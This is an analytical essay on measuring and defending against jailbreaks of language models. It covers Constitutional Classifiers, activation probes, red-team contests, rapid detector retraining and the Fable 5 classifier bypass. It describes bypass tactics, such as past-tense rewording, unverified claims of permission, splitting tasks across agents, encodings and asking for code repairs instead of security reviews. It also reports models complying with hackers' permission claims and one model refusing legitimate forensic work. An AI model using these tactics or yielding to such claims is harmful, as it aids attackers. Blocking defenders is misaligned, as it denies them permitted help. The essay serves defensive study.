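The three judges in the past-tense study put the success rate on GPT-4o at 88%, 65% and 73%. The lowest figure comes from Llama-3 70B, which was instructed to count a response as a success only if it gave specific harmful details that answered the request. The 73% comes from fixed rules that check for common refusal phrases. These rules are unreliable, since they counted 34% of the direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while the other two judges counted 1%. All three judges still found a much higher success rate for reworded requests than for direct ones.

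Repeated attempts magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly calls 2% of its replies unsafe. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

so a third of the requests would count as successful attacks. The 57% for single attempts on GPT-4o doesn't have this problem, which makes it more trustworthy than the 88%.

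In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace many errors to parts of the reply unrelated to the original question, such as text included to follow the jailbreak's instructions. Their system removes these parts, then counts a jailbreak as successful only if the rest shows that the model understood the harmful aim and answered completely. It was right on 97% of 330 replies labelled by people, but these all came from GPT-4o mini, so its accuracy on newer models could differ.

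*Intent Laundering* used GPT-5.1 both to reword the requests and to judge the replies. On a sample of 100 replies, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time about whether a reply was unsafe and 94% of the time about whether it was practical. High agreement is easier to reach when nearly all replies belong in the same category, as they did here. Golchin and Wetter mention this imbalance but give no figure that corrects for it.

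#### Whether the answer is useful to an attacker

The same human experts agreed with each other only 77% of the time, on average, about whether a reply was practical. The reported figure of at least 98% practical answers among replies rated unsafe is therefore less precise than it looks. A reply set in an invented world may also need adapting for real use, and nobody tested whether the instructions would work.

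*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost on biology test questions under 28 jailbreaks. Stronger models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks. Performance still tended to drop on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Developers therefore can't count on a jailbreak to make a model's answers worse, although most of these jailbreaks would not get past the separate classifiers that companies now use.

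### What real attackers wrote

In August 2026, the security company Cisco published an analysis of prompts that hackers had written for their own purposes. Its research group had collected logs from machines running AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had exposed the logs by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

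In the original report, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, people usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some claimed to own the machines they were targeting, and others called the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report security flaws. The report describes no elaborate disguises. In one case, a model called a planned mass mailing close to phishing. The sender claimed, without any evidence, that the recipients were his own former users, and the model dropped its objection and even suggested a reason why the claim might be true.

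One group's method was closer to the rewording in *Intent Laundering*. The group used neutral verbs in its instructions and split the work among many AI agents, so that no single request resembled an attack. Cisco Talos found almost no refusals in the group's records.

The logs support only part of Golchin and Wetter's argument. They write that even attackers with little skill rarely use overt language, but the logs show real attackers using it. One hacker openly called his traffic tests attacks, and another gave an assistant the persona of a criminal hacker. AdvBench-style requests lack the claim of permission that real attackers make, and often the long conversation around it.

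Refusals did sometimes hold. Models asked for proof of permission in several cases, and one refused to make changes to a live system. Another started objecting to building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had delivered a basic version. When one hacker's model refused, the hacker switched to an uncensored one. The report doesn't count refusals, so an attack success rate can't be calculated from it. Its sample is also limited to people careless enough to leave their logs exposed. Cisco also sells products that protect companies from such attacks.

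A claim of permission poses a different problem from a change of wording because, as with the supplier's request in Young's test of guard models, the message alone doesn't settle whether it is an attack. Even with the logs, Cisco Talos could not always tell attackers from security testers, and better training on rewordings won't solve this. A service could check a tester's identity or contract, but a stricter refusal rule would also stop people defending their own systems. In July 2026, during a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's main cloud-based language model refused to analyse the forensic data. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that the refusal delayed the company's response.

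## Constitutional Classifiers: training a detector from written rules

Anthropic supplements its Claude models' refusals with separate classifiers that check what people ask and what the model answers. Most of the detectors in the earlier cases learned from collected examples, so their coverage depended on which attacks had already turned up. For weapons-related topics, Anthropic instead writes rules for what is allowed and forbidden, then has a language model produce examples of both. The rules also apply to requests nobody has made yet, and the classifier can learn to catch those if the language model writes good enough examples of them.

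### From rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first system, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rules, called a constitution, list permitted and restricted topics in ordinary language. In an example from Anthropic's accompanying post (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

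A library could build a detector in the same way for an assistant that must not give away the solutions of mystery novels:

1. The librarians write the rules. The assistant may not name the culprit or explain how the crime was committed. It may recommend novels, describe their settings and talk about their authors.
2. A language model writes questions on every topic in the rules, with harmful and harmless answers to each. It has to be a model without safety training, because an ordinary one would refuse to write many of the harmful examples.
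3. Software makes altered copies of the examples by translating them, rewording them, recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks and combining these changes. This is called data augmentation, and the meaning has to stay the same.
4. The librarians add a large pool of ordinary, harmless questions and answers. Anthropic got its pool from contractors and did not use customers' conversations.

Augmentation supplies many edited and reworded variants, and the list of topics supplies new targets. New tactics are harder to cover because developers can only imitate styles they know. For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new attacks. They dropped this step from a later version because the examples meant to be harmless were too close to the restricted topics, which made the labels unreliable.

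The prototype's training data included altered copies of both harmful and harmless examples. Without the harmless copies, a detector can mistake the alteration itself for harm, as one did with spaced-out letters in Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment. Anthropic deliberately made one exception by training the classifiers to block any attempt to set up a code with Claude, whatever the message contains. They will therefore also block someone who only wants to play with ciphers.

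The list of permitted topics for the chemical-weapons classifier covers harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as forging banknotes. Forgery is on the list because this classifier should flag only chemical-weapons content, not everything that sounds criminal. Adding examples made from the permitted list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the training data already included the pool of ordinary questions.

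Harmless examples help a detector catch attacks because the developers set the threshold to keep false positives below a limit. Suppose a spoiler scores 0.7, while a permitted question about a novel's setting scores 0.8 because it mentions the murder scene. The library has to set the threshold above 0.8 to let the question through, so it misses the spoiler. Training on more permitted questions would lower the question's score and allow a lower threshold.

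### Checking the question and the answer

The first system has two classifiers, both made by fine-tuning a Claude model. The input classifier judges the prompt, and the output classifier judges only the answer. The output classifier has to work while Claude is still writing, because users see each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as Claude produces it. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer the first time this estimate exceeds the threshold.

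Suppose the library's assistant starts to explain how the cousin got into the locked room. The classifier's scores after three successive phrases are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6, the reader sees nothing after the third phrase.

In training, the label belongs to the whole answer, but the classifier gets a penalty at every token. The score that counts towards the penalty at token *t* is

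pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where sₜ is the classifier's score after that token, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. By the end, scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 count as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the system works in use, since one high score ends the answer for good. Training on the maximum from the start could be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would then affect the weights.

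An answer can reveal harmful information before the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues cut off each answer where the classifier would have intervened and had a language model assess the part a user would have seen. The model judged that part harmful in 1.17% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

### Automated tests of the first system

For the automated tests, the researchers took ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them in many ways. They discarded attempts that failed even on a model without safeguards. They also set aside 5,681 attempts whose disguises were not used in the augmentation. This makes it a held-out test of disguises, although the same team chose both the training and the test disguises.

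Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attacks by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. No single disguise got answers to all ten questions. The 95% may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset.

The output classifier did better on unfamiliar disguises than familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that a disguise unfamiliar to the input classifier may still lead to a familiar kind of answer. A reader can ask for the culprit's identity in many ways, but a useful reply still has to reveal it. They also suspect that some of these disguises made Claude's answers worse and therefore more suspicious.

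The cost in false refusals was low on average but much higher for people with questions close to the restricted subject.

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai | 0.38 percentage points more refusals than without them |
| Users' chemistry questions | A further 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused |
| MMLU, ordinary chemistry exam questions | 1.5% |
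| GPQA, expert-level chemistry questions | 26% |

The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. Expert chemistry questions naturally resemble questions about chemical weapons. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the expert chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes came partly from a limited understanding of the chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

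### The red teaming and the public challenge

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define this as a method that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. They focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need dependable help with most of them.

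Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to invite 405 people to attack the prototype. Participants tried to get it to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of expected details. An answer counted if it scored at least half the average for answers from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to meet that threshold on all ten questions.

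None of the 113 reports did. Nine answered more than six questions at half the detail. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. One report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

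Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public for a week.

| | Invited red team | Public challenge, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Largest single prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Nobody passed all eight levels of the public challenge in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic classed one entry as a universal jailbreak and another as borderline, because the borderline entrant had to supply parts of an answer and change the method for some questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks. The successful methods included role-play, encodings and replacing words that could give a request away, all of which change the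 form of the request.

The two results aren't directly comparable. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product, and some of its resistance must have come from that strictness. The estimate of 4,720 hours is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It comes from usage logs calibrated against the hours participants reported.

The grading could err in either direction. In the invited contest, some of the highest-scoring reports relied on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or on very long answers that earned points on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. In the public challenge, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result on a second run.

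#### Whether partial jailbreaks matter

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the invited contest aimed only at universal jailbreaks. He thought a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues have a rough model that explains their choice. An attacker has to complete *N* steps and succeeds at each with a probability of 95% given a full answer and 50% given half the detail. Based on their best red teamer, they assume full answers to 60% of questions and half-detailed answers to the other 40%. The average chance per step is then

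0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

For a 50-step process, safeguards cut the chance of completing every step from 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 2 in a million (0.77⁵⁰). With five steps, the chance falls only from 77% to 27%, so Willison's objection is stronger where the harm takes few steps. The model assumes that steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake, and Sharma and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

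### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing found a general weakness in the first system. It judged the prompt and the answer separately, so it could miss text that is harmful only in combination. For example, the answer "The gardener" seems harmless unless the reader knows that the question was who committed the murder.

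The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the question and Claude's answer together while Claude is writing. They didn't need a new training method, since their existing input classifier also worked on whole exchanges. Red teamers found jailbreaks about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier took 50% more compute to run.

To reduce computing, the developers added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the developers can set its threshold low. The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

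#### Probes of Claude's activations

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe like Fomin's, except that it uses activations from every layer and gives a score after each token. Claude has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes 377,000 calculations per token and a small separate model takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

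A harmful answer may open with the same words as a harmless one. If training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to score that shared opening at around 0.5. The researchers therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the penalty at each position *t* by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged raw score, positive when the probe leans towards "harmful", and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1 and raw scores of −2, −1 and 3, the weights are about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.98. Nearly all of the penalty then depends on the part that looks harmful, and the innocent opening can keep its low score.

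The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose exchanges had never been used in training, so it covered new people but the same subject. The probe almost matched a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. The two together did much better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* also claims that internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. The red teaming can't confirm that claim, because it tested the whole system and not the probe alone. Fomin's probes lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, which is a reason for caution.

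#### Results for cost, refusals and red teaming

In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues built a new version of the original system, shown in the first row.

| System | Classifier cost | Traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Found per million attempts |
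|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final, with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic says the final system costs about 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

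The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, measured over a month in which it scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic describes this as 87% lower than the first system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a small sample and from a classifier with different rules. The rebuilt first system refused 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

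The difference in jailbreaks found is also less certain than it looks in the last column. If the final system were as easy to break as the rebuilt first one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If discoveries are independent, red teamers would still find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, they would do so nearly half the time. Anthropic also changed the contest for the later systems, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks.

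### What finding no universal jailbreak supports

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Suppose such jailbreaks turn up at random, once every *m* hours on average. The chance of finding none in *h* hours is

e^(−*h*/*m*)

For *m* = 580 and *h* = 1,736, that is 5%. The result is good evidence against an average of, say, 100 hours per discovery, but it doesn't rule out 600. This applies only to people like the participants, with similar tools and rewards.

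Bounty hunters found no jailbreak of the two-stage system that produced answers to all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

Automated tools may widen that difference. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a press report by the Chinese outlet 智东西, human testers spent 430 hours on a biology classifier and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions, while Anthropic's automated system Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 test combinations.

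A contest's rules affect its result. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the invited contest paid for answers with half the detail, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger. Anthropic later paid extra for answers with at least 75% of the detail. Other rules made the attackers' work easier. In the public challenge, a grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked, and Anthropic could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers.

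Anthropic has kept testing for these reasons. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* reports that participants moved on to testing the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to assess the company's safeguards continuously, which a single contest can't do.

Red teamers also work on the questions they are given, while real users may do something nobody thought to test. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional check in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Those figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may have missed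 some misuse. But since June 2026 the check has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

### The biology rules for Fable 5

A broad rule covers harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately had the biology classifier block almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so someone asking about their own lab results got a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

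In the library example, this is like forbidding the assistant to discuss mystery novels at all. The rule catches every spoiler, including those worded in ways nobody has thought of yet, but readers can no longer ask for a recommendation.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules and describing permitted uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework should notice the largest difference.

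This supports one of the method's main claims, that developers can move the boundary by editing the rules. It also shows how much work the exceptions take, since "biology" is one word but its harmless uses had to be spelled out. It is less clear how much the change reduced detection. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), but gives no detection rate from before or after the change. The 85% figure isn't a false positive rate, because it doesn't measure the share of harmless questions that the classifier still blocks.

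Anthropic also keeps a safety margin by blocking some requests that are very probably harmless but close to the boundary. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. More detailed rules can't fully solve this, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same answer. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic handles such cases by checking who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

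## Retraining a detector after one reported bypass

A developer can retrain a detector on a bypass after someone finds it, instead of writing rules in advance. The fix will last only if the detector also learns to catch near variants of that bypass, because attackers can easily alter a method that has stopped working.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether one observed attack is enough to retrain a detector. They point out that even leading defences against jailbreaks had failed within hours of their release. So they measured how well a detector recovers after an attack succeeds, rather than looking for a defence that never fails. Their test, RapidResponseBench, uses models and attacks from 2024 and earlier.

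### Six strategies and their unseen variants

The benchmark covers six jailbreak strategies. Peng and colleagues gave each defence a few successful attacks per strategy, and only one per strategy in the hardest condition. They then tested each defence on new attacks that used the same strategies and on an unseen variant of each strategy.

| Strategy | Change in the observed attack | Change in the unseen variant |
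|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting the request | Adds translated words, misspellings and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Places the request inside a table or program to complete | Places it inside a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tries to change the model's rules about refusing | Adds a demand about the form of the answer |
| Many-shot | Puts many sample answers before the request | Uses more samples |
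| Crescendo | Approaches the subject over several messages | Also encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, with separate sets of 100 for the observed attacks, the new attacks and the variants. The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model had the guard model Llama Guard 2 in front of it.

### One attack and a thousand imitations

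A single example leaves a detector with many features to choose from. Suppose a reader got the library's assistant to name a culprit by disguising the question as a crossword clue. A detector trained on that message alone could learn the title of the novel, the word "crossword" or the length of the text. Peng and colleagues therefore produced more examples, a step they call jailbreak proliferation:

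1. They gave a language model the observed attack and a different forbidden request, such as how the thief opened the safe in another novel.
2. The language model summarised the strategy, which here is disguising a question as a crossword clue.
3. It then wrote a new attack that applied the same strategy to the new request.

They made 1,000 such attempts per strategy. The requests vary while the strategy stays the same, so the strategy becomes a better predictor of the label than any one title or phrase.

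The most successful method fine-tuned the guard model on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts, then reset its threshold so that the system would refuse as many harmless prompts as before. After training on one example of each strategy, attack success fell more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. If 60% of attacks had succeeded at first, fewer than 0.25% would now succeed with the same strategies, and fewer than 4% with the variants.

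In this illustration, training on one example considerably improved the guard's detection of variants, but they still get through 16 times as often as the familiar attacks. This difference matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each variant has an independent 4% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 56% of the time. For familiar attacks, with a 0.25% chance per attempt, the figure is 5%.

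The imitations account for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on the observed examples alone, repeated many times, 12% of attacks succeeded, counting both familiar strategies and variants. With the full set of imitations, about 1.3% did. The choice of language model to write the imitations mattered less. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, but it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

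Many imitations went wrong. One was supposed to be a request for a weapon but became a request for a device to warn the neighbours in an emergency. Its wording still resembled a jailbreak, but the request was harmless. If such failures stay in the training data labelled as attacks, they could teach the guard to flag harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

### Five ways to use the examples

Peng and colleagues compared five methods, all of which had the same examples and imitations.

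| Method | How it uses the attacks | Results on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained guard | Fine-tunes the guard model on them | The best of the five |
| Text patterns | Blocks prompts that match a pattern written from an attack | Much worse than on familiar strategies |
| Embedding classifier | Converts prompts into numbers that represent their content and trains a simple classifier on those | Much worse than on familiar strategies |
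| Examples for the guard | Shows the guard the five most similar attacks along with each new prompt | A smaller loss than with patterns or embeddings |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt before the model answers | Sometimes better than on familiar strategies |

After one example of each familiar strategy, the text patterns had cut attack success on those strategies more than 15-fold. They may have carried over less well because of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, though the experiment didn't test this. For each attack or imitation, the model had up to five tries to write a pattern that matched that text and none of a set of harmless prompts. The system then blocked any prompt that matched at least one pattern.

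Suppose one attack on the library's assistant reads, "Pretend you are the butler and confess." A pattern that matches "pretend you are", then any words, then "confess" also catches the same sentence about the cook, but it misses "Imagine being the gardener. What would you admit to?" A looser pattern for any sentence about a character's feelings or deeds would catch this variant. It would also match harmless questions, so it would fail the check. Narrow patterns are therefore more likely to pass. A long list of them works rather like Facebook's list of fingerprints for the Christchurch video, which covered each version only after someone had found it.

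More imitations roughly halved attack success against the text patterns and the embedding classifier. They made little difference to the defence prompt, which had outperformed the patterns and the retrained guard when there were no imitations. A developer who can't generate good imitations might therefore choose a different method from one who can.

### What the benchmark takes for granted

RapidResponseBench assumes that someone notices successful attacks after the model has answered. Peng and colleagues argue that a developer may be able to review answers later even when reviewing them during the conversation would be too slow or expensive. In the experiment, a version of Llama-3 70B decided which attacks had succeeded. A real monitor would miss some, and those would never become training examples. If it detects a random one in 100 successes, an attacker will on average have succeeded about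 100 times by the time the developer has a first example to train on.

That delay is tolerable if each successful attack does little harm. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid retraining may not be enough where a single answer could cause serious damage. They also expect that attackers who know how a developer repairs its detector could design attacks around the repair. The benchmark doesn't measure this because its types of variant were chosen before the repair.

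The guard may also have learned parts of some variants from other attacks, since it trained on all the strategies together. The PAIR variant adds misspellings, stray characters and translated words, all of which occur in the observed ReNeLLM attacks. The Crescendo variant encodes messages, as the observed Cipher attacks do. Luz de Araujo and Roth left out whole classes of functions, but RapidResponseBench has no test that leaves out a whole strategy.

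AdvBench is another reason for caution. Golchin and Wetter found near-copies in it, so some of the test requests were probably almost the same as training requests, even though no request appears in more than one of the three sets.

The test on harmless prompts was also easy. Both the test prompts and the harmless training examples came from WildChat, a collection of questions people had asked ChatGPT. Its publishers had filtered out inappropriate content, which will have removed many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. All five methods refused more WildChat prompts than before, though the retrained guard refused only slightly more. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the guard's good result to its having become better adapted to WildChat.

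### The request that got past Fable 5's classifiers

In June 2026 Anthropic had to make a similar repair under much greater pressure. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had extra classifiers that made it suitable for the general public. Only a few organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive work in a programme called Project Glasswing.

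Fable 5's filters were strict from the start. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, they were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. The article gives the question "What is protein?" as an example. But on the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads red teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days, its jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a task in which the model used software tools.

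Researchers at Amazon found a much simpler method. The fullest public account is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of security flaws. Anthropic had sent her the researchers' paper, and Luta Security, the company she runs, published her account. She explains that the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked it to do that instead. They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several more steps and some work by hand.

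The library's assistant could have the same gap. It might refuse to tell a reader who committed the murder, then replace "butler" with "cousin" when the reader submits a plot summary that blames the butler and asks for corrections.

Repaired code also reveals flaws, because anyone can compare it with the original. If the classifiers are there to stop people finding flaws, the request for repairs was a near variant of the request for a review. Moussouris disagrees, arguing that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that the requests worked because they were defensive. On that view, they were harmless and Fable 5 was right to answer them. Anthropic considers them borderline, and says its safeguards block such requests only as a precaution.

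The hardest part of the output to classify is code that shows how to exploit one of the flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concern centred on such "proofs of concept", which security teams also use to understand and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Several less capable models could also find the same flaws.

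That is good evidence that these answers gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the method was harmless, because the researchers used flaws that weaker models could find. The comparison doesn't show whether asking for repairs would also have made Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a model of its class can find.

### Export controls and suspension

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the use of such controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use the models. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

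The company and the government described the bypass very differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* calls it a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and says nobody had reported a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This account is hard to reconcile with Davies's description of malicious answers, unless Anthropic considered those answers minor too.

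Officials told Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. One official accused Anthropic of brushing off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details and had only demanded that the company take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a report that the government also suspected a China-linked group of using the same method. Anthropic disputed this, and it is unclear what evidence the officials had.

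Moussouris's account supports Anthropic's. More than a hundred security experts signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is evidence of how much defenders valued the models, but it is weak evidence about the bypass, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. She also thought the method was easy to use. She argued that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk (Kahn, 2026).

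In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told a congressional committee that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards whose failure had led to the order and the repaired version, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

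The government let about 100 organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That wording doesn't make clear how much of the change came from the repaired classifier and how much from a better understanding of the original report. Lutnick also said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

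### The safety margin

Anthropic's description of the bypass as borderline depends on the safety margin, the set of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose the library's detector gives a question about the culprit a score of 0.9 and a question about how many suspects have an alibi a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, it blocks only the first. Rewording the questions lowers both scores by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.4, so both get through. A threshold of 0.5 would still block the reworded question about the culprit and let through only the one about alibis, whose answer gives little away. But the library would then have to refuse everyone who asks about alibis in the ordinary way.

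Anthropic thinks the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were minor, because they unlocked behaviour in the margin but not the behaviour it most wants to block. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal jailbreaks.

A margin can catch variants the developer didn't anticipate, but only if they lower the score by less than the margin. If another rewording lowered the culprit's score from 0.9 to 0.4, the lower threshold would not stop it. The same rewording may also lower the score more for one request than for another.

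After restoring access, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers should distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
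| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models and tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already known flaws | Allow |

Amazon's requests fall into different risk categories. Fixing known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. Writing exploits is high-risk, even though much weaker models could have produced the one demonstration in the report.

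### What the new classifier is known to catch

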